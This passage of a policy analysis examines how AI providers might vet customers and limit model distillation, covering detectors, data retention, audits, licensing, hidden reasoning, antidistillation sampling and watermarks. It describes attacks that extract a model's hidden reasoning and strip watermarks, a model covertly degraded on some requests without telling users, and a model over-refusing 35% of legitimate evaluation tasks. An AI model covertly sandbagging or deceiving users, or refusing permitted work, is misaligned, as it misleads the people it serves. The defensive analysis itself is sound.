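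The error rate per customer can be much higher than the error rate per request. At a rate of 0.1% per request, an honest customer that sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors were independent. One that sent 10,000 would almost certainly have several. A provider that treated every blocked request as a sign of distillation would therefore suspect nearly all of its large customers. It would instead have to look for customers with far more blocks than expected for their volume, and nobody has published the error rate of such a test.

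An average can also hide much higher rates for particular customers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, after treating science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". The evaluators were doing legitimate work. Those safeguards were for dangerous knowledge, not distillation, so this too is only a parallel. But a distillation detector's mistakes would probably be just as uneven, mostly affecting firms that test models, label data or train small models with permission.

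The 90% catch rate is the most generous assumption in these calculations. It might be realistic for customers who try to extract hidden reasoning. For a customer that only saves the answers it gets from normal use, $t$ is no higher than $f$, and the formula reduces to $k/N$. In the larger program, only one flag in 1,000 would be right, the same as picking customers at random.

### When the provider cannot look

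All of this is possible only if someone can read the traffic and connect it to a customer. Many business customers pay for arrangements that prevent this, often for good reasons. A hospital or a bank may have to keep its data confidential, so a request for zero data retention is not suspicious in itself.

A provider can still see some of a customer's use under zero data retention. The model has to process each request, so a classifier may be able to check it then, and the provider needs a record of usage to bill the customer. But the provider can't go back and examine earlier conversations. Khilar's detectors compare each week's queries with those of the previous four weeks, so they need a record of those queries. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions of concern and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.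 It could not have searched conversations it hadn't stored.

Cloud platforms create a different gap. CNAS explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon Web Services, not to Anthropic. Amazon can see all four kinds of signal, but it promises customers that it will not share their prompts or outputs with model developers. Anthropic may therefore see little or nothing of the account. Amazon may not make full use of what it sees. CNAS says that privacy commitments can limit how cloud companies use such data internally, that their security and sales teams often hold different parts of it, and that contracts can leave it unclear who is responsible for stopping distillation.

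A provider may see the prompts that come through a routing service without being able to tell which user sent them. The service can also spread one user's requests across several providers. It holds the records that would link those requests, but according to CNAS it has no duty to share them.

A case in Anthropic's September report, about biological misuse rather than distillation, shows how these arrangements can hinder a provider even after it has found a problem. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

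Anthropic found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service that hid the content of their work. Its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, and Anthropic probably learned much of what it knows from those. It banned every account it could connect to the platform and worked with partners to shut down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

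Anthropic cites cases like this one to argue for data retention, which some restricted programs already require. The argument is at least as strong for distillation. Anthropic discovered the virus research because a classifier blocked one alarming request, but a distiller's programming questions would probably raise no alarm when they were sent. Without retained data, a provider that became suspicious months later would have no record to search.

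## Vetting designs that test purpose

A provider cannot observe a customer's intentions, so no vetting design tests purpose directly. The provider can instead compare a customer's activity with its stated plans, limit what the customer can do, or give it more to gain from honesty than from deception. OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of this in their restricted programs, mostly to prevent misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The same designs would make distillation much harder for a contractor or a thief, but would do far less to stop a company that saves the answers its own engineers receive.

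### A declared use and a matching quota

OpenAI describes its most thorough purpose check in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The model is a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, and only approved organizations can use it. Before granting access, OpenAI reviews whether the applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, suitable research governance and the ability to control who uses it. It also checks the business's identity. Afterwards, OpenAI looks for use that is "materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose", and for changes in the use case or the group of users. It can respond by asking questions or by narrowing or revoking access.

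OpenAI relies on this check more than usual. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although the model should still refuse to help with weapons. It also left out the automated monitors that its more widely available models use to block unsafe answers in real time.

A narrow approval makes some distillation easier to notice. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is about as capable as GPT-5.5 outside biology, so a drug company could use it to solve thousands of programming problems, but those requests would clearly not be drug research. A company training a rival biology model would be much harder to spot, because its questions would fit the approved purpose.

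Applicants to OpenAI's other restricted programs must also describe their plans, giving a professional use case in *Request Daybreak Access* and proposed uses in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI acknowledges on the Daybreak form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

An applicant's answers can have legal force. OpenAI's *Ζητήστε πρόσβαση στο Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Greek application page for the program that became Daybreak, includes the contract terms in English. The applicant warrants that its answers are true and must tell OpenAI in writing if they change. A false answer or an unreported change is a material breach.

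That helps because a false statement on a form is easier to prove than training on a private machine. If a company declared that it would only patch its own software, and OpenAI later found it selling transcripts, OpenAI would not have to show that any model had learned from them. The terms also lift the usual limits on the customer's liability, raising the possible legal penalty. However, the customer promises to cover only what OpenAI owes to third parties, not OpenAI's own loss from a copied model.

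A provider can also turn the declaration into a limit. The setup for Daybreak includes usage or budget limits, according to OpenAI. Such limits test purpose only if OpenAI bases them on the work that the customer described. Suppose a provider grants the declared daily use $U$ plus a share $h$ of spare capacity. Over $T$ days, a distiller could collect at most

$$hUT$$

tokens on top of the declared work. For the software company with 10,000 engineers and 1 billion output tokens a day, 20% of spare capacity would allow 18 billion extra tokens in 90 days, nearly three times DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set. Even 5% would allow 4.5 billion. To keep the extra below 1 billion, the provider could leave only 1.1% to spare, and the engineers would hit the limit in any busy week.

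A quota can therefore rule out a harvest like Alibaba's but not a narrow one. A dishonest customer might also overstate its needs, though the provider can compare the request with the customer's headcount. Nor does a quota stop a customer from reusing answers it receives in its declared work.

### Named users and per-user keys

OpenAI's terms for the cybersecurity program cover people as well as companies. OpenAI approves specific API keys and user IDs, and the customer may give access only to staff who need it. The customer is responsible for all activity under those credentials, may not share them with outsiders, and must report suspected misuse immediately.

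Daybreak adds technical controls. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them for a particular user or project. Requests to GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialized security model, must also come from a network address on an approved list. A thief who copied a key for that model would therefore also need access to the customer's network.

Per-user keys give the provider a much better baseline. Matching the R1 dataset in 90 days would take 71 million tokens a day, which is a small part of the software company's output but 710 times what a single engineer uses. The distiller would need to control 7,100 of the 10,000 engineers' accounts to keep each one within 10% of its normal use. A contractor with one login or a thief with a handful of keys could not do that.

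A contractor who saved only the answers they got in normal use would have about 9 million tokens after 90 days, roughly 0.14% of the R1 dataset. But that is close to the 11 million tokens of worked answers that might teach a small model grade-school math, so naming users does not protect narrow skills.

It also doesn't restrain the customer itself, which decides who gets the keys. Management can collect the outputs from every engineer without changing how anyone uses the model. A company may also run hundreds of automated agents under one project key, in which case the provider knows which project sent a request but not which person was behind it.

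### Ownership and model-training businesses

A provider could ask every applicant whether it, or any company with the same owners, trains AI models or sells data to companies that do. The cybersecurity programs do not appear to include this question, and adding it would take almost no effort.

Asking applicants whether they train their own models would also extend their duty to report changes. Under OpenAI's terms, that duty applies to information on the application form, so customers don't have to report changes to anything OpenAI never asked about. If the form included this question, a software company that began training its own model a year later would have to tell OpenAI or be in breach.

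A "yes" would be a reason to ask what the models are for and where their training data comes from, not to refuse automatically, since many companies train small models for harmless reasons. The part about selling data matters as much as the part about training, because a data vendor could truthfully answer that it has never trained a model and still supply transcripts to a laboratory that does.

Ownership is harder to establish, and documents alone might not have connected MiniMax to its proxy service. CNAS suggests that when the government sanctions a reseller, it should tell providers to look closely at new intermediaries with the same staff, payment channels, infrastructure or routing patterns. This could expose a business that had changed its name, but it would not help detect a previously honest company breaking the rules for the first time.

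### Retention, and who receives the alerts

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began limiting zero data retention for its strongest models. By default, it keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, while automated systems check them for harmful content. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models, three called Fable and three called Mythos. Anthropic said the policy would not change consumer plans, because the company already stored those conversations.

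As a temporary exception, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications while Anthropic introduces a replacement. Anthropic also lets some companies that build products on Claude offer the same option to their business customers, under terms it agrees with each company. Such an intermediary could give its users stronger privacy but leave Anthropic with even less evidence of what they do.

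Thirty days of stored conversations is a short record for catching distillation. Khilar's detectors need 35 days of queries, unless the provider keeps numerical summaries of the older text. If a rival model appeared four months after its developer collected the outputs, the provider would already have deleted the conversations, unless it had opened an investigation before the deletion date.

Banks and other regulated companies told Anthropic that even this much retention was difficult. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that Anthropic designed with more than 100 of them. The customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of that data and send any alerts to the customer's staff. The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants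 to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations.

OpenAI still offers zero data retention for its strongest models and criticizes providers that require customers to give it up. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that also looks for patterns across many interactions. When it raises an alert, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only the category and severity. OpenAI says customers must set up this system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

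| Arrangement | Who controls access to the text | Who receives an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for its strongest models | The provider, for at least 30 days | The provider |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | The customer | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, through its own storage or encryption keys | The customer in full, and OpenAI by category and severity |

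Sending the alert to a bank makes sense if someone has stolen its key or a contractor is secretly copying outputs, because the bank has every reason to act. But if the customer itself is distilling and only the customer receives the alert, it learns that the system has detected it. OpenAI's version is better in that case because OpenAI can suspend the account based on the signal. OpenAI would still have to judge the customer's explanation without seeing the text, unless the customer chose to share it.

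The two companies' examples of what these systems detect also omit distillation. Anthropic mentions attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, as well as stolen or leaked credentials. OpenAI mentions repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts and threats disguised as routine research. Some of these patterns overlap with a distillation campaign, but a company distilling a model by asking ordinary programming questions would match none of them.

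### Audits and duties passed down to subcontractors

Most of these designs examine the customer's use of the model. An audit could examine what happens to the outputs afterwards.

Current terms give providers limited power to check how customers use their models. Anthropic can make reasonable requests to verify a customer's use, and OpenAI can demand additional documents or assurances under its cybersecurity terms. A stronger clause would let an independent auditor inspect the customer's training data. The auditor could compare short codes computed from the outputs the provider had served with codes computed from the customer's datasets, so neither company would have to show its text to the other.

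A match would be strong evidence. The provider would only need to find its outputs in the training set. It would not have to prove what the model had learned from them, which Maldonado expects to be hard in court. However, simple codes would miss rewritten answers, and the provider would have to keep the codes for longer than 30 days. The customer could also leave the incriminating dataset on a machine that the auditor never sees.

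Audits can deter customers without covering all of them. If the provider audits a share $a$ of customers each year, and an audit finds distillation with probability $b$, the annual probability of being caught this way is

$$p = ab.$$

In the earlier example, a customer stood to lose $40 million. If an audit of a customer who was distilling had a 50% chance of detecting it, auditing 5% of customers a year, or ten in a program of 200, would deter a customer with less than $1 million to gain. To deter a customer with nearly $10 million to gain, the provider would have to audit half the program every year. Large companies might not accept that, and small ones might not be able to afford it.

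These requirements don't cover contractors unless the customer passes its duties on to them. To do that, the customer would have to forbid contractors to keep or resell outputs and require them to accept audits. In the government version of its cybersecurity program, OpenAI already lets contractors and security vendors use the model only to support the approved government work. The terms exclude commercial product development, resale and use by other companies further down the chain.

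For most applications, the important duty would be not to sell logs like those SenseTime bought. A ban on such sales, backed by a right to audit, might deter an honest application owner who starts to receive offers for them. Daybreak avoids the problem by forbidding customer-facing products.

A provider might also try to stop outputs from leaving the customer, but this can conflict with the purpose of the access. In Project Glasswing, warning other people about software flaws is part of the defensive work. Anthropic says the early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Quartz (2026) reported that the company changed the rules in May 2026 so that partners could share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. A rule against distillation would have to distinguish such findings from the full transcripts, which are more useful for training.

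### Periodic re-approval

A customer's purpose can change after approval, for example when an application owner learns what its logs are worth. If approval expired after a fixed period, the owner would have to describe its business again, and the provider could compare the new description with a record of actual use.

OpenAI's published terms come close to this. Applicants for Daybreak must be willing to answer further questions after they gain access, and OpenAI requires participants in the earlier program to report changes. Neither requirement sets a date for customers to reapply. A customer that says nothing may therefore keep its access until OpenAI notices a problem.

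The interval between renewals matters because a customer can collect a useful dataset quickly. If a customer's purpose changes at a random point in the year, the next annual renewal is six months away on average. At 71 million tokens a day, the customer would have collected nearly 13 billion tokens by then, about twice the R1 dataset. With quarterly renewals, the average would be around 3.2 billion. These figures assume that the renewal exposes the change, which a customer determined to lie could prevent.

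Renewals would be more reliable at removing forgotten access. The provider could require the customer to confirm every user and replace every key, which would cut off a contractor who had finished the job and a thief with an old credential. Quarterly paperwork would burden small companies, though, so a provider might require it only from data vendors, resellers and customers with very large quotas.

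### A license to distill

A license gives customers a reason to reveal their purpose. The provider would sell permission to train on its outputs, at a set price and under set conditions. A company that wanted a small model for sorting documents could buy the license and stop worrying about a ban. Economists use the term screening when a seller designs its offers so that different kinds of customers identify themselves by what they choose.

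Let $F$ be the fee plus the cost of meeting the conditions. A customer that would otherwise distill in secret is better off with the license if

$$F < p(L + V),$$

where $p$ is the chance of being caught, $L$ the legal penalty and $V$ the value of continued access. With $40 million at stake and a 2% chance of being caught, the customer would pay up to $800,000. If it thought that it could never be caught, it would pay nothing. An honest customer would pay for a different reason, because it has no intention of breaking the contract and can only distill with permission. Its limit is what the small model is worth to it.

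Price alone cannot screen out rivals, because a rival gains more from distillation than almost anyone else. Suppose a bank would gain $2 million from a document-sorting model, and a rival laboratory would gain $50 million from training on the same teacher. Both would buy an unrestricted license at any fee below $2 million, but only the laboratory would buy one at a fee between $2 million and $50 million.

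The conditions have to burden the rival more than the honest customer. The best candidate is a requirement that the student model stay on the provider's servers. The bank only needs the small model to work, so it would still gain most of its $2 million. The laboratory wants weights it can build on and release, so a hosted student would be worth little to it. OpenAI's distillation tools worked this way when they were introduced in October 2024. Customers saved a larger model's answers and used them to fine-tune a smaller OpenAI model on the company's platform.

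Even with such a condition, the provider would have to monitor the licensed tier, because a customer could buy a license for document sorting and pass the saved answers to a laboratory. The provider could also limit the license to one subject and keep the training examples on its own servers, but customers would still see many of the answers.

Licensing would also make a detector's flags more accurate, because fewer harmless customers would be flagged. Suppose that out of 10,000 customers, 10 are secretly training rival models and 200 are training small models that the provider would approve. A detector flags 90% of both groups and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 9 rivals, 180 harmless trainers and about 10 others, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be for rivals. If nine in ten of the harmless trainers bought a license and the provider exempted them, there would be about 37 flags,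 and 24% of them would be for rivals.

Providers could profit from these licenses. A license for a document-sorting model does almost no harm to the provider's main business, so nearly the whole fee is a gain. A customer who is refused may distill an open model instead, without paying the provider anything. Providers have a reason not to license rivals, but hospitals and banks don't compete with them. A license would also address Maldonado's concern that badly designed rules could prevent American developers from using distillation while foreign ones carried on.

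The case for selling permission to distill is weaker for the most restricted models, because the student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards, as Anthropic warns. A fee cannot compensate the public for the risk of dangerous biological or cyber work. There is no public evidence that selling permission has reduced unauthorized distillation, and Anthropic would not have sold a license to the Chinese laboratories it caught distilling its models without permission.

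### What banks, exporters and drug distributors do

Other industries have tried for decades to judge how customers will use what they buy. Three American regimes closely resemble the designs above.

The Treasury's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) requires banks to identify their customers and the people who own or control those customers, understand the nature and purpose of each relationship, and keep monitoring the accounts. Separate rules require banks to report transactions above a certain size that have no apparent lawful purpose or are out of character for the customer, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. OpenAI's system for GPT-Rosalind similarly compares actual use with an approved purpose.

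The results suggest that such monitoring takes a lot of work for each success. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) that a sample of American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Neither figure measures how many criminals the checks deterred. Banks have one advantage over AI companies because a law protects them from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering.

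Exporters rely more on what the buyer tells them. Buyers of some controlled goods have to sign a statement of who will use the goods and for what. The Commerce Department's "Know Your Customer" guidance lists red flags, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers or a buyer who turns down routine installation. An exporter who sees a red flag must ask about it, and must not avoid learning the answer. Otherwise, the exporter generally has no duty to check the buyer's statements. A request for a billion tokens a day from a ten-person company would be an obvious red flag for an AI provider.

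The department can also send officials to check whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. In October 2022 it threatened tighter restrictions on companies whose governments blocked these visits. In August 2023 it removed 27 Chinese companies from its list of buyers it could not verify, after completing checks on them. This is reasonable evidence that inspections work better when backed by a penalty. But false statements remain common enough to sustain a large trade in smuggled AI chips. An earlier CNAS report estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024.

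Drug distributors must watch for suspicious orders of controlled drugs and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Federal rules define these to include orders of unusual size or frequency, and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. Yet distributors shipped nearly 9 million opioid pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. The problem was easy to detect, but the distributors earned money from each shipment. A cloud platform that earns money from each token could face the same temptation to overlook suspicious customers.

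Stronger enforcement can help. In Florida, the death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by about half between 2010 and 2012, after the state acted against clinics that supplied the drug freely. The state combined police raids, limits on dispensing by doctors and a prescription database, so nobody can say how much the monitoring of orders contributed. A pharmacy could also buy from several distributors, each of which saw only its own sales, so in 2018 Congress required the DEA to tell distributors how much a pharmacy was buying in total. AI providers have the same problem when customers split their queries between several companies.

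Checks on who is buying and how much could carry over to AI, but checks on where the goods went mostly could not. A smuggled chip is missing from the address on the end-use statement, diverted pills are missing from the pharmacy's stock, and laundered money has to arrive in another account. But a software company that sells copies of its AI transcripts still has the originals, and an inspector would find the code in the company's products, as expected.

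Normal usage is also harder to define for AI. A distributor can estimate how many pills a town of 400 people needs, but a company's legitimate use of AI may multiply within months as it adopts agents. However, an AI provider can often see what each request is for as it responds, while a chip exporter has no comparable view of how a chip is used after it leaves the warehouse.

### How the designs compare

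The table rates each design against a customer that distills the model for itself or sells its outputs, a contractor or intermediary that copies those outputs, and a thief who uses the customer's tenant. No provider has published a trial of these designs against distillation, so the ratings are judgments based on the mechanisms and examples above.

| Design | Dishonest customer | Contractor or intermediary | Compromised tenant |
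|---|---|---|---|
| Declared use with a matching quota | Prevents very large harvests, but not reuse of normal answers | Caps extra queries, but not the sale of existing logs | Caps what the thief can collect |
| Named users and per-user keys | Weak, because the customer assigns the keys | Strong against one contractor's extra queries, weak against an application that logs its users | Strong if the thief has only a few keys |
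| Disclosure of ownership and model training | Makes a lie a breach of contract, but does not detect it | Useful for data vendors and resellers | No effect |
| Retention by the provider | Helps with unusual queries, but not with reuse of normal answers | Helps trace unusual queries to an account | Strong if the thief's use differs from the customer's |
| Logs and alerts held by the customer | Weak, unless the provider also receives a signal | Good for a customer's own contractors, poor if the intermediary is the customer | Strong, because the victim wants to act |
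| Audits and duties passed down | The best chance of finding reused answers, if the customer has not hidden them | Good if contracts bind every subcontractor | Little effect until after the theft |
| Periodic re-approval | Forces a customer whose purpose has changed to admit it or lie | Removes old logins and prompts a new look at intermediaries | Cuts off old keys if each renewal replaces them |
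| Licensed distillation | Separates harmless trainers from rivals, but does not stop a rival | Gives honest data vendors a legal route | No effect |

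## The case for limiting what outputs reveal to every customer

No vetting design deals well with a company that saves the answers its own engineers receive, because its requests look the same as an honest customer's. A provider could instead limit what anyone can learn from the outputs, which doesn't require judging a customer's intent. It matters less who receives an answer if the answer is of little use for training a rival model.

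Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that in solving distillation, "ultimately, there is a technical question". The measures it describes mostly involve detecting suspicious use, such as users scoring the model's responses or generating large amounts of synthetic data. Limiting outputs for everyone takes Brockman's idea further, because it also covers customers that a detector would never flag.

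### Hiding the reasoning

The most common limit is to hide the reasoning trace. Claude, GPT and Gemini models give customers the full answer but only a summary of the reasoning. The answer to a programming problem contains working code, while the trace also contains what the model tried first, why it changed its approach and how it checked the result. The Frontier Model Forum counts training on these traces among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation.

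Hiding the reasoning trace completely is difficult because an agent that works in many steps has to continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI therefore passes that reasoning back and forth in encrypted form. According to OpenAI, the distillers it shut down in the summer got hold of reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking the encryption.

OpenAI changed the system for GPT-6.2 to tie hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). If someone changes an earlier message, the system discards all the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI also trains the model to refuse requests for its reasoning, and runs classifiers on requests, the text of answers, and the values the model sends to outside tools.

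A vetted software company that only wants working code can comply with all of these limits and still build its training dataset. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which requires only ordinary outputs. Hiding reasoning traces also doesn't stop a customer from using the model to grade a student model's work, because a grade doesn't include a trace.

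OpenAI deals with those uses by contract. Since November 20, its usage policies have forbidden customers from using its models to write training data, create tasks, grade answers or filter data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. The ban also covers customers, such as data vendors, who do this work for someone else and train no model themselves, but it relies on them to keep their promise.

### What the companies measured

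Anthropic announced in October that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The figure counts reasoning tokens, not distillation of every kind. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The figure also covers only Anthropic's own systems, according to 日本時事新聞.

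A distiller that used to get 10 billion reasoning tokens would now get between 100 million and 1 billion. That is far fewer than the DeepSeek-R1 dataset contains, but still plenty to distill a narrow skill. The estimate would also leave out distillers that had moved to a cloud platform or to accounts that Anthropic hasn't linked to a campaign.

OpenAI tested its defenses by having six AI models play the attacker. They saw only what an outside customer would see and adjusted their approach based on the replies they got. Their attempts to extract the model's reasoning about an earlier question succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the defenses changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

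A success rate of 0.2% makes it much harder to collect reasoning traces at scale. DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set included roughly 600,000 reasoning examples. If each success yielded one trace, collecting that many would have taken about 1.1 million attempts at the old rate and 300 million at the new one, which is about twice the size of Alibaba's entire campaign against Claude. But the test could include only methods that OpenAI's models thought of, and human attackers might do better.

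### Exact traces against summaries

Keeping traces secret is worthwhile only if a student model learns much more from them than from summaries. To test this, OpenAI had a teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra do programming and defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI then trained one copy of a student model on the teacher's exact traces and another on the summaries that customers see. Both copies received light reinforcement learning afterward.

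OpenAI gave the students two security tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The largest reasoning budget was about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Test and reasoning budget | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, largest budget | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
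| ExploitBench, largest budget | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, about 16,000 tokens | After | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on exact reasoning traces helped when the student model had a large reasoning budget. With a small budget, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because the one trained on exact traces had learned to reason at greater length than the budget allowed. OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning limits how much capability a distiller can transfer.

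The same results also show the limits of hiding the traces. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 73% as high as the one trained on the traces on ExploitBench and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro. Some of that performance came from the starting model and the reinforcement learning, which a rival would also have.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic about summaries. They trained a small student on material derived only from the summaries and answers that any customer receives, and compared it with a student trained on full traces. With an open teacher model, the first student did worse straight after distillation, but reinforcement learning closed almost the whole gap. The two kinds of student also ended up performing similarly when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6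 and GPT-5 mini. Javaheri and colleagues think a defense will probably fail if the output still contains enough information to work out roughly how the model reached its answer.

Their student models had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tasks were in mathematics. OpenAI's gap remained after reinforcement learning, on harder tasks and with a much stronger teacher, but OpenAI did only light reinforcement learning, and a determined rival would do more. Hiding traces probably slows distillation of long, difficult work but does little to protect skills that a student model can practice by itself once it has a reasonable start.

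Neither OpenAI's experiment nor the two companies' extraction figures measured a vetted customer training on ordinary final answers.

### Outputs that teach poorly

A provider could also try to make the text itself bad training material. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Such safeguards could in principle work even against a customer that saves only normal answers.

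Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed the best-known method. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token, and the method favors those that would harm a student that learned to imitate them:

1. The provider chooses a small model, the proxy, to stand in for the unknown student, and a task that it wants to protect.
2. It works out which small change to the proxy's weights would make the proxy worse at the task, and applies that change to a second copy.
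3. For each possible next token, it compares the two copies. If the worsened copy gives the token a higher probability than the original does, then training on that token would push the proxy toward worse performance.
4. The teacher chooses such tokens more often than it otherwise would.

Let $p_P$ be the original proxy's probability for a token $x$, $p_{P'}$ the worsened copy's probability, and $\epsilon$ the size of the change. The token's score is

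$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p_{P'}(x) - \log p_P(x)}{\epsilon},$$

and the teacher, whose own probability for the token is $p_T$, picks it with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\hat\Delta(x)\right).$$

Here $\tau$ controls how random the teacher's sampling is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher's sampling is normal.

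The teacher in the experiment had 7 billion parameters. The student had 3 billion and came from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher could still answer 70% of math problems correctly while producing traces that made the student worse than it was before training on them. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's own accuracy had dropped to 20%.

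Further training can undo most of this defense's effect on the student. Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with even smaller models and three strengths of the defense, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students taught under the two milder settings had nearly caught up with one taught on normal traces, and did better than a model that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, because it made the teacher so bad. A provider would struggle to sell a model with even the 10% loss.

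Later methods try to do less damage to what honest customers read:

- *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites a trace after the teacher has finished, so the teacher's answers stay as accurate as before. It reports that the method works against students of up to 32 billion parameters.
- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace, to make the defense harder to notice.
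- *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling could make a model switch languages in the middle of an English math problem or write garbled fragments. It proposes a method that produces cleaner text.

It matters that these countermeasures are hard to notice, because a distiller can throw away any spoiled examples it finds. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies run quality checks to detect them.

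All these methods mainly protect reasoning traces, which leading providers already hide. A final answer leaves much less room for choices that would harm a model trained on it. If a customer asks for code and the code works, it is a good training example, and a provider that made it a bad one would be selling broken code.

### Marking outputs so that a student can be traced

A watermark can reveal distillation afterwards, though it doesn't stop it. At each step, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two groups, and the model favors one group too slightly for readers to notice. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which is why researchers call such watermarks radioactive.

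To test a suspected student, the provider collects $T$ tokens of its output and counts how many, $G$, belong to the favored group. If the key puts half of the tokens in that group, an unrelated model should produce about $T/2$ of them. The provider can then calculate

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}},$$

which measures how far the count is from chance. With 100,000 tokens, an unrelated model should give about 50,000 favored tokens, plus or minus 158. A count of 51,000 gives a $z$ of about 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests if the tokens were independent.

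Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that this can work even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. At that share, they could detect the watermarked text with less than a 1 in 100,000 probability of the result arising by chance.

Of the measures here, only marking could help with the software company that reuses its engineers' answers, because those answers would carry the mark. Marking would raise the customer's chance of being caught, which is usually the weakest part of deterrence, without requiring the provider to read any customer's prompts. It would also help with an application whose owner sells its logs, since the mark would still be in the text after several resales.

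The provider would need a different key for each customer to find out which one the text came from. With 10,000 keys and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match on each, a model that wasn't trained on any customer's text would still match at least one customer about 10% of the time. A much stricter threshold would fix that but require more text.

A match would identify the account that received the text, but not the person who passed it on, who might be a contractor or a thief. The customer may also have published the text legitimately. If a software company releases code that Claude wrote, another developer could train on it without knowing where it came from.

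Watermarks are also fragile. Javaheri and colleagues note that methods based on subtle patterns in text often fail once someone rephrases the text. In 2025, Pan and colleagues tested radioactive watermarks and found that a distiller could completely remove the inherited mark while the student kept what it had learned. Code is harder to watermark because many of its tokens have only one correct choice, so the model has fewer places to leave a mark. Watermarking is therefore most likely to catch a careless company that doesn't expect anyone to check for a watermark.

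### Secretly altered answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the responses they collect are less useful for training. Unlike hiding reasoning or watermarking outputs, this requires the provider to judge which customers intend to distill, so it is subject to the detector's errors.

Anthropic learned in June 2026 how customers react to this kind of secrecy. In its safety report on Claude Fable 5, called a system card, the company said the model would be less effective on requests about building frontier AI models, such as designing training infrastructure, without telling the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The safeguards against distillation were visible to users.

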